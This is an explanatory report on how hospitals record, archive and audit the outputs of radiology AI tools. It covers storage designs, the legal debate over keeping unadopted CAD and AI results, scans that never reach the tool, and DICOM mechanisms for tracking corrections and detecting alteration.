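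No log setting can capture a question that a doctor pastes into a chatbot on a personal phone. The log is also weak evidence about what caused an outcome, because it only records the order of events. In Bern, the share of patients who had a lactate test within four hours was 74% after an alarm, compared with 60% at other times. The alarms may have prompted the extra tests, or the doctors may have noticed the same decline as the model.

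Noori and colleagues also warn that people may start to aim for better numbers. For example, a developer could reduce the number of recorded errors by narrowing the definition of an error. They recommend that hospitals set their methods of analysis in advance.

### Radiology systems with a separate store

Several radiology departments had built separate stores of AI results before MedLog appeared. *Implementation and prospective real-time evaluation of a generalized system for in-clinic deployment* (Hawkins, Olson and colleagues, 2023) describes one at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). It served three tools under evaluation, which outlined brain tumours, outlined the livers of potential donors and looked for hip fractures. The team wanted to give doctors easy access to the results without adding unproven output to the clinical record.

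The UCSF system sends each result to XNAT, a free program for managing imaging studies. A radiologist viewing a scan in the PACS can click a button to open the matching result in a web browser. The page includes a feedback form, which for hip X-rays asks for the radiologist's own reading and their opinion of the AI's reading. XNAT stores the model's name and version with every result. If a doctor redraws a tumour outline, the software saves the new outline as a separate copy and shows its volume beside that of the original.

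This preserves much of what AIRA preserves but doesn't require hiding objects in the archive. The hip-fracture study also had a staff member spend about a minute on each examination, checking that the images were relevant and good enough before passing the AI result to the two doctors who assessed it.

However, a separate store is one more system to maintain. Hawkins and colleagues estimate that each tool's storage and feedback form take about a week to program, and warn that the underlying software may lose support. If a hospital retires such a store without moving its contents, the links in the PACS will stop working.

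Another system processed 1,748 lymphoscintigraphy examinations, which follow a radioactive tracer through the lymph vessels. Radiologists corrected 146 of the AI results, or about one for every 12 examinations. Each correction updated the radiology report immediately, and a database stored both the results and the corrections. Collecting the corrections took little extra effort because radiologists made them while writing the report. All 14 users who answered a survey agreed at least somewhat that the system fitted into their work.

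Mayo stores AI results in a restricted section of its general image storage and uses separate software to track the runs and email technical staff when one fails. Cook and colleagues distinguish between technical failures, in which a run produces nothing, and algorithmic failures, in which it finishes but the output is useless, such as an outline in the wrong place. Software can detect technical failures automatically, but a person has to look at the output to find algorithmic ones, even if the log is complete.

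*A Cloud-Based System for Automated AI Image Analysis and Reporting* (Chatterjee, Duda and colleagues, 2024) describes a system at the University of Pennsylvania that uses both an archive and a log. The system measures the density of the liver and spleen on abdominal CT to detect excess liver fat. It sends outlines to the PACS for radiologists to check and sends the measurements to the reporting software. It also adds every measurement to its own database and logs when each file arrives or leaves and when each analysis starts and stops. The AI server deletes the scans after a week, so anyone re-examining an input later must get it from the archive.

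The database makes it easy to follow results over time, but the entries need to include the settings. Over 60 days, 6.4% of the scans showed a liver density below the cut-off for excess fat. Radiology Business' *How a health system automatically integrates AI results into radiology reports* gives a figure of 8.7% for 3,920 examinations between May 2023 and February 2024. The difference may come from different definitions rather than drift. The hospital's report template also counts a scan as positive if the liver is much less dense than the spleen, and 2.2% of the scans in the 60-day period met that second test.

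For the same 60 days, Chatterjee and colleagues traced what happened to every scan that might have qualified:

| Stage | Scans | Lost since the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible according to the billing code | 3,178 | |
| Reached the AI server | 2,697 | 481 |
| Passed the technical checks and ran | 991 | 1,706 |
| Results reached the PACS and reporting software | 784 | 207 |

An investigator using the archive alone would learn only that 2,394 eligible scans lacked a full set of results. The server's records explain most of these cases. The server rejected 1,706 scans for reasons such as unsuitable slice thickness, and another 207 analyses finished but their results were not delivered.

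Those 207 failures came in batches, and the team traced them to network faults that developed after the server had run for more than a week. The team now restarts the server on a schedule. The liver measurements should still be in the database, because the system saves them there after each analysis.

The server could not log the 481 scans that never reached it. The team found them only by separately searching the hospital's reporting database, much as Horii and colleagues found their missing scans by starting from the department's log books.

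## The case for storing only what a clinician has adopted

A run log and an archive that follows AIR both keep AI output that no clinician has endorsed. Some radiologists object to this, at least in the permanent patient record, where they would store an AI result only after a clinician has reviewed it and used it in a report. Otherwise another doctor, or the patient, could mistake a false finding for a diagnosis. They also worry about lawsuits. If a radiologist disagrees with the tool and turns out to be wrong, the patient's lawyer can show the stored result to a jury.

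### What the American practice parameter recommends

The *ACR-SIIM Practice Parameter for Imaging Artificial Intelligence (AI)* advises against communicating or permanently storing AI outputs unless a qualified physician has incorporated them into the normal reporting workflow. The American College of Radiology (ACR) wrote the guidance with the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine (SIIM), and SIIM (2026) announced in May that the College's council had approved it. The copy on the College's website has no adoption date and a few unfinished sentences, so the final wording may differ.

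A qualified physician here is someone who can read the scan without the tool and has the training to judge its output. A surgeon or patient who opens the study later may have neither skill. The parameter therefore recommends that practices consider whether their tools release outputs straight into the patient's record or only after review, and who can see those outputs. It also warns against treating triage software as a diagnostic device. Such software only moves suspicious scans up the radiologist's list, but a stored flag that reads "suspected haemorrhage" could look like a diagnosis a year later.

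The word "incorporated" is ambiguous. A radiologist who writes that the tool flagged a nodule, but that the nodule is really a blood vessel, has arguably incorporated a finding they rejected. The parameter advises practices to consider whether radiologists should report the AI output and any disagreement with it, and notes that some states may require radiologists to report the output.

The same document says that practices "may" monitor how often physicians override or modify results. A practice can't count overrides without a record of what physicians overrode. The document does not specify where to keep that record, and it leaves the retention and purging of AI results to each practice's policy. The easiest way to reconcile its advice on storage with its advice on monitoring is to put the unadopted output in a separate log.

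A hospital that deletes unreviewed output could cite the parameter in its defence, but the College warns that its guidance does not set a legal standard of care. Courts have differed in how they treat such guidance. The Iowa Supreme Court declined to treat one of the College's standards as a national standard, while a concurring judge in Arizona called such guidelines useful for working out what a doctor owed the patient.

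### What happened to the marks on mammograms

Radiologists had the same argument 20 years earlier over computer-aided detection (CAD), software that marks suspicious areas on a mammogram. The radiologist reads the mammogram alone, then looks at the marks and decides whether any of them matter. *Modern Breast Cancer Detection* cites a study by Freer and Ulissey in which radiologists rejected 97.4% of the marks. At that rate, an archive that stored every mark would consist almost entirely of marks a radiologist had dismissed. If a cancer later developed at the site of one, the software would appear to have found it first.

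Most practices seem to have thrown the marks away. In AuntMinnie's *CAD marks to save or not to save* (2005), an engineer at the CAD manufacturer R2 Technology estimated that radiologists had discarded more than eight million CAD interpretations. No professional society had told them what to do, and the experts disagreed:

| Adviser | Advice | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Matthew Freedman, radiologist and expert witness | Keep the marks | Missing marks look like concealment, and stored ones may show that the software missed the cancer too |
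| R. James Brenner, radiologist | Keep them | The patient's lawyer could accuse the radiologist of destroying evidence |
| Gerald Kolb, consultant with a law degree | Keep them | Marks that a radiologist used belong to the patient record, and they prove that a billed analysis took place |
| Leonard Berlin, radiologist | No duty to keep them | The signed report is enough, and a jury will assume that a radiologist who dismissed a correct mark was wrong |
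| Thomas Greeson, healthcare lawyer | No duty to keep them | No law or professional rule requires it, and the marks may be impossible to reproduce |
| Richard Anderson, head of a malpractice insurer | Use your own judgement | A stored mark can help or harm the radiologist |

Greeson worried that CAD could mark a spot on one run and miss it on the next, even with the same film. A radiologist who had kept only the printout with the mark could not prove years later that the mark was the exception. This is a fair objection to keeping a single printout, but a log of every run would answer it by showing the runs that found nothing.

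Freedman also advised practices to write down a policy and follow it every time, because saving some marks and discarding others would look bad in court.

Eight years later, *Legal Ramifications of Computer Aided Detection in Mammography* (Mezrich and Siegel, 2013) reported an online survey answered by 45 radiologists. Of these, 24.4% routinely archived CAD output and 71.1% rarely or never did. Most (82.2%) worried that archived marks would lead to more lawsuits or greater liability. The sample was small and self-selected, so the percentages are rough.

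### The Ohio case

The best-known court case, *Gray v. Fairview Gen. Hosp* (Ohio Court of Appeals, 2004), involved a CAD result that nobody had stored. A radiologist had read Diane Gray's June 1998 mammogram as normal. Doctors diagnosed her with breast cancer in March 2000, and she sued. The defence called Michael Ulissey, co-author of the study with the 97.4% rejection rate, who had run the 1998 film through a CAD system. The system marked nothing, and the jury found for the radiologist.

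Gray's side appealed, arguing that the CAD result was hearsay, a statement made outside court and offered as proof of what it asserts. The judges disagreed because the hearsay rule applies only to statements by people. They did not decide whether the software was reliable. Gray's lawyers had not raised that objection at the trial, so the judges asked only whether admitting the testimony had been an obvious and serious error.

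Brenner, Ulissey and one of the defence lawyers later wrote an article about the ruling. According to Ridley, in *CAD results as evidence in Ohio trial may open door to future*, they took the ruling to mean that an appeal court had accepted CAD results as reliable supporting evidence. That interpretation goes further than the judges did.

The Ohio case weakens the argument for deletion. As long as the hospital keeps the mammogram, either side can later run software on it, possibly a newer version than the one the radiologist used. *Tackling medicolegal concerns in PACS* (Ridley, 2015) reports Berlin's view that it was inconceivable for a court to let a lawyer or expert rediagnose an old mammogram with future CAD software. Yet the Ohio jury had heard about a CAD analysis made years after the original reading, although the defence had commissioned it.

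Courts do not accept every computer image, however. In *Rodd v. Raritan Radiologic Associates*, also from 2004, a patient's lawyers used digitised mammograms to show a New Jersey jury what the radiologist had seen through a magnifying lens. According to Archer Law, the appeal court ruled the images inadmissible without a witness to establish what they represented. A stored AI overlay could raise a similar problem, because it shows what the tool marked but may reveal little about what the radiologist looked at.

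There seems to be no published ruling yet on a stored result from a modern imaging AI tool.

### How mock jurors judge a disagreement

Diagnostic Imaging's *Ignoring breast CAD findings need not breach standard of care* describes a study which concluded that experienced radiologists do not breach the standard of care by ignoring CAD marks in areas they judge benign or normal. That conclusion does not settle whether jurors would agree.

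Michael Bernstein and colleagues tested this with more than 1,300 members of the public, as Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes. They used two invented lawsuits, one against a radiologist who missed a brain bleed and the other against a radiologist who missed a chest abnormality in a patient who died after treatment was delayed. The team randomly assigned participants to five versions. One left out AI, and the others varied in whether the AI had found the abnormality and whether participants learned its error rates.

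The results for four versions of the brain case were:

| Version of the case | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No AI | Over 56% |
| AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| AI also missed the bleed, and participants learned its error rate | One-third |
| AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

The radiologist missed the bleed in every version. The share of people who sided with the patient was almost 25 percentage points higher when the AI tool found the bleed than when it also missed it. Bernstein calls this an "AI penalty" and suspects that people think of AI as magic that gets everything right.

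The error rate in the third row is the false omission rate, the share of a tool's negative results that are wrong. The imaginary tool that missed ten bleeds among the 940 head CTs it did not flag has a false omission rate of 10 ÷ 940, or about 1.1%. Bernstein says that knowing about AI errors also made people more sympathetic to radiologists who contradicted the tool.

The researchers then tested whether the radiologist's way of working mattered. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 participants read about a similar case. Nearly 75% held the radiologist liable when the radiologist had reviewed the scan once, compared with 53% when the radiologist had reviewed it twice. AJMC (2026) notes that a second review may not help if the AI also misses the abnormality. If these results hold in real malpractice trials, a record of when radiologists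 opened the scan and when they saw the AI result could help them prove that they had looked twice.

Reading a description of a case is very different from sitting through a trial, so the percentages do not predict real verdicts. The difference between agreement and disagreement is still large enough to take seriously.

It could also lead radiologists to start accepting findings they doubt, if they expect a stored disagreement to count against them. Penn State Health News' *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* (2026) mentions separate research in which AI prompted physicians to change their minds about treatment. In the monitoring data, such acceptance would show up as rising concordance.

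### Where the patient record ends

A hospital can delete AI output more freely if the output is not part of the patient record. Nobody settled whether CAD output is part of it. Berlin argued in 2015 that a CAD mark is like an informal chat with a colleague, which helps the radiologist but does not become a medical record. Mezrich and Siegel replied that radiologists bill for CAD, at an average of about $12 a study in many places, but do not bill for chats. They compared CAD to a formal second opinion, which a radiologist would be uncomfortable throwing away. Ridley reports that lawyers were increasingly telling Siegel that anything used in a clinical decision is part of the record.

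Under that rule, a finding that the radiologist considered and rejected would probably count, while a result that nobody opened might not. The rule resembles the American privacy law HIPAA, which gives patients access to records that a provider uses to make decisions about them. But HIPAA's definition of those records governs patients' access, not what a court can order a hospital to produce. Where the hospital keeps the file can also matter, as it did at Ohio State.

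Keeping a run log outside the patient record would not by itself keep it from a patient's lawyer. American courts generally let each side in a lawsuit demand relevant material, whether or not the hospital counts it as part of the patient record, unless a legal privilege protects it.

A separate quality file may have some legal protection. Many states protect the work of committees that review doctors' performance. The federal Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 protects material a hospital assembles to report to a patient safety organisation, but excludes original patient records and information the hospital keeps separately for other purposes. A committee's analysis of why a tool failed is therefore more likely to be protected than a log that software writes automatically during routine care. State rules differ and there seems to be no ruling on AI logs, so a hospital should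 not promise its radiologists that the file will stay confidential.

Deletion carries its own legal risk, spoliation, which means destroying evidence that a party had a duty to keep. A court may let the jury assume that the missing evidence was unfavourable to that party. Berlin argued that spoliation law does not reach CAD marks because they are not medical records. That may be true of routine deletion before anyone complains, provided no retention law applies. But once a hospital expects a lawsuit, it generally has to preserve relevant evidence of any kind.

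### What deletion would cost

A hospital that stored only adopted findings could lose the evidence most useful to its own radiologists. Mock jurors were most lenient toward a radiologist who missed a bleed when the AI had missed it too. But a tool's negative result rarely gives a radiologist anything to adopt, and many reports would not mention it. If the hospital discards the result, the radiologist cannot prove that the tool found nothing.

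The hospital would also struggle to calculate the error rates that made jurors more lenient. The imaginary head CT tool flagged 60 scans, 20 of them wrongly. If radiologists adopt the 40 correct flags and the hospital deletes the rest, every flag left in the archive is correct and the tool looks perfect. The hospital can no longer calculate that a third of the flags were false, or that 1.1% of the negative results were wrong. It could quote the manufacturer's figures, but those come from other patients and perhaps other scanners.

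For *Current Available Computer-Aided Detection Catches Cancer but Requires a Human Operator*, researchers at the University of Texas Medical Branch studied patients with biopsy-proven breast cancer from 2019 and 2020. The hospital stored CAD data for only a limited time, so the researchers had to exclude patients whose data they could not access, and they could use only the most recent readings.

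The American College of Radiology's monitoring service, Assess-AI, also needs the AI output. Tessa Cook, who chairs the College's informatics commission, writes that the service combines this output with the radiologist's report and details from the DICOM file. Hospitals can investigate cases in which the output and the report disagree (American College of Radiology, 2026). If a hospital submitted only adopted results, it would have almost no disagreements to investigate.

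Patients might also lose a useful comparison if unadopted marks aren't stored. Siegel suggested that a radiologist reading a follow-up mammogram could look again at the areas CAD had marked the year before. A mark that seemed meaningless then may seem important if the tissue has changed.

A hospital can avoid misleading other clinicians without deleting AI results. It can put adopted results in the patient record and keep the rest in a restricted log, or hide rejected results in the archive, as AIRA does. Neither arrangement removes the legal risk, because a court could still order the hospital to produce the hidden material.

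Radiologists can reduce that risk by explaining important disagreements in the report. AIRA stores a rejection without a reason, so on its own the record shows a jury only that the radiologist overruled the tool. A sentence such as "the area flagged by the AI is a normal blood vessel" would show that the radiologist had looked at the spot and made a judgement. Freedman advised in 2005 that a radiologist is better off defending a mistake than having no data at all.

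## Does the archive hold everything the model received and returned?

A hospital can decide to keep every AI result, adopted or not, and still have an incomplete record. Some scans never reach the model, and the archived image may differ from the one the model analysed. Some outputs never become files that an archive could store.

### Scans that never reach the tool

In 2023, a breast-screening service in Aberdeen tried out an AI tool called Mia on routine mammograms. Of 17,153 eligible women, the service never sent the images of 4,992 (29.1%) to the tool, because an old coding error ended a mammographer's session after 30 minutes of inactivity (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026, *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*).

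Routine reading found cancer at almost the same rate in the women whose scans never arrived (10.2 per 1,000) as in the others (10.3 per 1,000), so their absence probably did not distort the accuracy figures. But these women did not get the benefit of the tool. It led to the detection of 11 cancers that routine reading had missed among the 10,889 women in the final analysis. At the same rate, it would have led to the detection of four or five more among the women whose scans were missing.

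Routing also depends on labels. The Aberdeen system sent a case only if it had exactly one of each of the four standard views and the DICOM data gave the patient's sex as female. A woman's mammogram with the wrong sex recorded would not have been sent. If staff later corrected the label, the archive would show an eligible case with no AI result and nothing to explain why.

Other labels are often missing. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* reports that the series description named the projection, the direction of the X-ray beam, for only 56.5% of 22,274 chest X-rays. In 2.9% of those, software relying on it would have treated a side view as a frontal one.

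Brady and colleagues recommend using another AI model to work out from the images themselves which body part they show and whether the patient received contrast dye. *Deployment and validation of an AI system for detecting abnormal chest radiographs* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022) describes a system at a Vietnamese hospital that selected chest X-rays by their labels, then used a classifier to check that each one was a frontal view and mark the rest as invalid. The classifier can reject a knee X-ray mislabelled as a chest, but the label filter excludes a chest X-ray mislabelled as a knee before it reaches the classifier.

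### Images made for software

Software changes a mammogram considerably before a radiologist reads it. *Subcategorisation of Data for AI Models in Healthcare* describes two steps. The machine first corrects for faults and unevenness in the detector, producing a "for processing" image with far more shades than the eye can distinguish. The manufacturer's software then adjusts contrast and sharpness to make a "for presentation" image for the radiologist.

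Some tools need the raw "for processing" image. The software in *Breast density effect on the sensitivity of digital screening mammography* requires raw, uncompressed mammograms because it calculates breast density from the physics of the exposure. But most PACS store only the processed version, according to *Technical specification of a framework for the collection of clinical images* (Mackenzie, Halling-Brown and colleagues, 2025). Hospitals generally discard the unprocessed images to save on storage, and the imaging machine deletes its own copies after a time.

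Nobody can recover the unprocessed image from the processed one, so an investigator could not repeat the tool's analysis. Running the tool on the processed image would be a different test, and manufacturers sometimes change their processing software. Hospitals can choose to keep the unprocessed images. At the British site in the breast-density study, 57,877 women attended screening over three years, and raw data were missing for only 17 examinations.

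### What Supplement 252 adds for CT

CT had no equivalent file type until 2026. Multi-energy CT, which measures how tissue absorbs X-rays of different energies, created the need for one. DICOM's *For Processing CT SOP Classes* (2025), a set of slides on an early draft, links the growth of this technique to a new kind of detector that counts individual photons. The scanner produces "basis images", which are not usually diagnostic themselves. Software combines them into many kinds of picture, such as a map of iodine dye or a simulated scan without dye.

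DICOM's *Supplement 252* (2026) adds three file types for CT images marked "for processing". These images go into a separate series so that nobody mistakes them for diagnostic images, and viewers would normally skip them. A diagnostic image made from basis images can include a reference to them. An ordinary CT image made directly from the scan data would not, but it can have the same acquisition identifier as the basis images. An investigator could use these references to trace an iodine map to the exact basis images used to make it.

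The supplement became part of the standard in the 2026c edition, dated 10 June 2026 (DICOM, 2026). Manufacturers still have to build it into their products, and hospitals have to decide whether to keep the files, because the supplement notes only that such images "may also be archived". It also requires any system that sends the new files to be able to send ordinary CT images, in case the receiver does not accept the new ones. An older archive could therefore receive a normal-looking scan while the images the AI tool analysed went only to the tool.

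### Copies that no longer match the input

CT tools often work on thin slices, which show small structures well but take up a lot of storage. A department might reconstruct a 300 mm chest scan as 300 slices of 1 mm for the software and 60 slices of 5 mm for the radiologist, then delete the thin slices after the report. The archive still has a chest CT, but a 4 mm nodule that ran through four thin slices may now fill only part of one thick slice and blur into the lung around it. If an investigator sends the thick slices to the tool, it may reject them, as the liver tool at the University of Pennsylvania rejected scans with unsuitable slice thickness.

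Hospitals may also compress old scans, which can permanently discard detail. Destounis, Somerville and colleagues (2010), in *Perceived Sufficiency of Full-Field Digital Mammograms*, tested mammograms compressed by 20 to 1 and 40 to 1. Fifteen radiologists could not reliably pick out the less compressed image of a pair. This reasonably supports compressing images that only people will look at, but a model may respond to pixel differences that people do not notice, so it could return a different result for the compressed copy.

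Even an untouched copy in the archive differs from what the model received. *Mammo-FM* (2025), which presents a research model for mammography, describes software that first converts each image's pixels to 256 shades, sets every value below 40 to zero and crops away the background. It then uses the DICOM labels to flip the image to a standard orientation, and resizes it to 1,520 by 912 pixels. If the cropped breast measured 3,040 by 1,824 pixels, the model would receive one pixel for every four in the archive. Any tissue with a value below 40 would turn black, and a wrong label could give the model a mirror image.

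A hospital does not need to store this intermediate image if it has the original file and the exact preprocessing code, because it can repeat the steps. With a commercial tool, it will probably need the vendor's help to do so.

Archives also lose scans outright. *Diagnostic capabilities of artificial intelligence as an additional reader* reports retrieving only 5,271 of the 22,621 mammograms sought from a screening programme, even with help from the PACS company. The programme's PACS had not been updated since 2009.

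### Outputs that never become files

Negative results are easy to lose. *How do AI markings on screening mammograms correspond to cancer location?* describes a Norwegian project in which a tool scored examinations from 1 to 10 but supplied no marks for scores of 1 to 7. Twenty-six of the cancers found by screening had scores in that range. An investigator can learn that the tool rated those examinations as low risk, but not whether it detected anything at the tumour site.

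In the Vietnamese system, the equivalent information never existed, because one model calculated the probability that an X-ray was abnormal, and another looked for the abnormality's location only if that probability was above 0.5. The system did calculate a probability for every X-ray it accepted, but the results that Nguyen and colleagues compared with the radiology reports contained only a 0 or a 1. Such a record doesn't distinguish an X-ray that scored 0.49 from one that scored 0.02.

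Fuller output lets researchers test other thresholds afterwards. In Aberdeen, de Vries and colleagues had enough output from each mammogram to calculate that a stricter threshold would have sent 896 cases for extra review instead of 1,345, and would have found 10 of the 11 additional cancers. They could not have calculated this from the original flags alone.

A change in reading order may leave no DICOM object. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial at five English hospital trusts that switched AI prioritisation on or off at random each day. The tool returned marked-up X-rays to the PACS every day. On the "on" days, it also sent a notification to the worklist for each X-ray it rated as suspicious.

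The median time to a report was 34.1 hours with prioritisation and 47 hours without it. Patients did not get a CT scan or a cancer diagnosis any sooner, but the notifications affected when staff read the X-rays. An investigator could not tell from the marked-up image alone which X-rays had been prioritised, so they would also need the worklist's log.

A system designed to collect results has no obvious place to record refusals and crashes. *Assess-AI Ingest Specification* (Bialecki, 2024) lists the data that hospitals must send to the American College of Radiology's monitoring service. Each row must include an AI result and details such as the model, software version and date. None of the required fields records that the tool refused a scan, never received it or crashed while processing it.

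Published accuracy studies can omit failures in the same way. *Diagnostic Performance of Artificial Intelligence in Chest Radiographs* excluded X-rays for which the AI reading was unavailable for technical reasons. These exclusions, along with those for poor image quality, removed 67 of 851 patients. The accuracy figures therefore cover only cases in which the AI returned a reading.

### Whether the radiologist saw the result

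The archive can show when an AI result arrived, and the reporting system can show when the radiologist signed the report. If the result arrived first, the radiologist could have seen it before signing. A PACS may also log who opened the study, but some viewers load every series automatically, so a log entry for the AI series does not prove that anyone looked at it.

The report itself can be better evidence. In the system that Chatterjee and colleagues built, the liver measurements enter the report only if the radiologist calls up a template while dictating, so their presence shows that the radiologist asked for them. It does not show that the radiologist checked the outline of the liver, because the fields fill in automatically. If the measurements are absent, the radiologist may still have looked at the result and decided to leave it out.

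It can be easier to prove that nobody saw a result. In Aberdeen, the system withheld the AI results during routine reading. It later released 1,345 of them, all for women the AI had recommended recalling for more tests when the human readers had not. For the other 9,544 women, the AI result cannot have influenced the readers.

A member of the Aberdeen team timed the extra reviews with a stopwatch, and 63% took no more than 30 seconds. The team also recorded why reviewers dismissed the tool's findings. In 53.6% of dismissals, earlier mammograms showed no notable change. Few hospitals could spare staff to observe reviews this way, but software could do much of the same work by saving the radiologist's first reading before it displays the AI result and logging the time of each step.

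The English chest X-ray trial had no such separation, because staff could open the tool's marks from the start. Woznitza and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell what the staff would have found without the tool. The AI output and the report disagreed for 30.3% of the X-rays. Some of the reporters may have considered the AI finding and rejected it, while others may never have looked at it.

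### How often scans and results go missing

Published failure rates vary widely, partly because studies start counting at different points. *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs* reports that the software excluded 1.4% of X-rays because of the patient's age or the projection and analysed all the rest. That count seems to begin with X-rays already selected for the software, so it would not include routing errors.

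| Source | What happened | Share |
|---|---|---|
| de Vries and colleagues | Nobody sent the mammograms to the tool | 29.1% of eligible women |
| de Vries and colleagues | The tool excluded the examination | 10.4% of examinations sent |
| Chatterjee and colleagues | The CT scan never reached the AI server | 15.1% of eligible scans |
| Chatterjee and colleagues | The scan failed the technical checks | 63.3% of scans received |
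| Chatterjee and colleagues | The result was ready but never arrived | 20.9% of completed analyses |
| *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs* | The software excluded the X-ray | 1.4% of X-rays in the study |

*Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding detection* gives technical failure rates of 1.9% to 5.2% for tools that detect bleeding in the brain. These are second-hand figures from a meta-analysis, and the original studies may have defined failure differently.

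Some of the exclusions in the table are correct, because a tool should reject a scan outside its intended use. The record needs to include the reason for each rejection so that the hospital can tell a proper rejection from a fault.

### What each set of records can measure

Suppose a hospital takes 10,000 chest X-rays that are eligible for an AI tool. The router never sends 300 of them, and the tool refuses another 200. It flags 900 and clears 8,600. Suppose also that follow-up later confirms an abnormality in 500 of the 10,000:

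| Group | X-rays | Truly abnormal |
|---|---|---|
| Never routed | 300 | 15 |
| Refused | 200 | 25 |
| Flagged | 900 | 400 |
| Cleared | 8,600 | 60 |

The high share of abnormal X-rays in the refused group is realistic, because some tools refuse X-rays taken with the beam entering from the front, and staff often use this view for patients who are too ill to stand.

The hospital can calculate different rates depending on what it has kept:

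| Rate | Calculation | Records needed |
|---|---|---|
| Flags that were correct | 400 ÷ 900 = 44% | Flagged results |
| X-rays flagged, out of those analysed | 900 ÷ 9,500 = 9.5% | All results |
| Clear results that were wrong | 60 ÷ 8,600 = 0.7% | All results |
| Abnormal X-rays caught, out of those analysed | 400 ÷ 460 = 87% | All results |
| X-rays refused, out of those received | 200 ÷ 9,700 = 2.1% | All attempts |
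| X-rays never routed | 300 ÷ 10,000 = 3% | All attempts and a list of eligible X-rays |
| Abnormal X-rays caught, out of all eligible | 400 ÷ 500 = 80% | All results and a list of eligible X-rays |

Calculating the accuracy rates also requires the follow-up data. The tool catches 87% of the abnormal X-rays it analyses, but only 80% of those the hospital takes. A log of every attempt would account for only part of this difference, because it would omit the 300 X-rays that were never routed to the tool. A log that began only when the model flagged something, like the one in the tetanus pilot, could be used to calculate only the first rate in the table.

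### Checkpoints that discard what they reject

Now suppose the hospital adds a quality checkpoint before filing, and a checker deletes 100 of the false flags. The archive then holds 800 flags, of which 400 are correct. The tool's apparent success rate has risen from 44% to 50%, although the tool is no better. The 100 X-rays whose results the checker deleted also look the same in the archive as the 500 that the tool never analysed.

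The technologist's checkpoint can cause a similar gap. If the scanner sends an X-ray to the tool before the technologist has checked it, the tool may analyse an image that the technologist then rejects, and that image never reaches the archive.

A checkpoint can reject items without losing them if it sends them elsewhere. AIRA avoids this loss by filing the AI result first and hiding it later. *Pilot deployment of a cloud-based universal medical image repository* describes another design, in which the router sends scans that no model can handle to a database for manual analysis and unsatisfactory results go to a separate failure database. The paper is a plan for a pilot, so it does not show how well the design works in practice.

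### Reconciling the counts

A hospital can find many of these gaps by comparing counts at each step. In the invented example, the list of completed examinations has 10,000 X-rays and the router's log has 9,700. The tool's log has 9,500 results and 200 refusals, and the archive has 9,400 results after the deletions. Staff can then investigate the steps where the count drops. Comparing the counts daily would also help them catch faults that come in batches, such as the network errors at the University of Pennsylvania.

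Comparing totals can mislead because gaps on the two sides partly cancel out. For the last two months of 2020, Nguyen and colleagues had 6,585 AI results and 6,687 radiology reports, a difference of only 102. When they matched individual records, they found 6,285 pairs, which left 300 AI results without a report and 402 reports without an AI result.

Some of those records may have had a match that the team's rules missed. The hospital's PACS and its information system did not share accession numbers, so the team matched records by patient number and time. The scan had to fall between the patient's check-in and check-out. The report had to come within 24 hours of the scan, so a later report would have counted as missing.

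Carrying the accession number through every step would avoid most of this guesswork. If the tool runs outside the hospital on images with coded identifiers, the hospital also has to keep the table that links each code to the original examination for as long as it keeps the log.

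## Can the record show that it has been altered?

Even if the counts match at every step, somebody may have changed the entries since. Suppose a tool returned "no bleed" for a head CT that did show one. A year later, with a lawsuit coming, an administrator changes the stored result to "bleed suspected". Hospitals have three kinds of protection, and each does a different job:

- Access control limits who can change the result. It does not stop this administrator, who has permission.
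- An activity log records who did what and when. It may show that the administrator updated the study, but not what the result was before. The administrator may be able to edit the log as well.
- An integrity check shows whether the content is still the same as when the hospital recorded it. It does not identify the person who changed it.

A tamper-evident record needs the integrity check. That is awkward in an imaging archive, because staff are supposed to change what is in it.

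### How archives handle corrections

IHE's *Imaging Object Change Management Extension* (2019) notes that, besides correcting, merging and splitting studies, staff withdraw bad images and delete old studies when the retention period ends. Hospitals also move whole archives to new systems, which may encode the same image differently. An alarm triggered by any file change would go off for all of these, and staff would soon learn to ignore it.

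IHE wrote its change management profile to solve another problem, which is that several systems often hold copies of the same scan. If staff correct one copy, the others keep the error. Suppose a technologist picks the wrong patient from the worklist. Under the profile, the correction goes like this:

1. The correction software makes new copies of the images with the right patient and order details, and sends them to the archive.
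2. It also sends a rejection note, which lists the original images and gives the reason for rejecting them.
3. The archive hides the originals.
4. Other systems that hold copies can hide them too when they receive the note.

AIRA hides AI results with the same kind of note. What the archive does next depends on the reason in the note, as IHE's *Imaging Object Change Management*, a summary of the profile, and the 2019 extension explain:

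| Reason for rejection | The original images | The rejection note |
|---|---|---|
| Poor quality | Hidden or visible, depending on how the hospital configures the archive | Kept, and available to some systems |
| Risk to patient safety, such as a wrong label | Hidden | Kept, but not given out |
| Wrong worklist entry | Hidden | Kept, but not given out |
| Retention period over | Deleted | Deleted |

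In the last case, the archive deletes the note because the note contains details of the patient and the procedure. The archive then need not keep any evidence that the scan existed or that someone deleted it for a lawful reason.

The corrected copies are also hard to trace. IHE's committee wanted each replacement to contain a reference to the image it replaced, which "would improve traceability". DICOM rejected the change to its standard that this required, and the committee then dropped the idea. The replacement also keeps the original procedure's start time. If an AI tool analysed the original images, its result still refers to them, and an investigator who opens the corrected study has no standard way to trace the corrected images back to the originals.

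A simple correction to a patient's name leaves even less evidence. Under a separate IHE profile, the archive receives a message with the new details and updates its records. Nobody has to create new images or a rejection note. If three archives then hold three versions of a scan, the profile has no method for finding the authoritative one, as the committee acknowledged.

IHE Europe describes a newer profile, Reject Analysis and Monitoring, that standardises how systems store and retrieve rejection notes as structured reports, so that departments can study their quality problems. A proposed addition to DICOM would let staff withdraw a rejection and make the images available again. An investigator would then need the whole sequence of notes, because the latest one would not show that the images had once been hidden.

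### What a DICOM signature protects

DICOM has its own method for detecting changes to a file, the digital signature. The software calculates a hash, a short code of fixed length that depends on every bit of the data. It then encrypts the hash with a private key that only the signer should have, and stores the result in the file. Anyone with the matching public key can later decrypt the stored hash and compare it with a newly calculated one.

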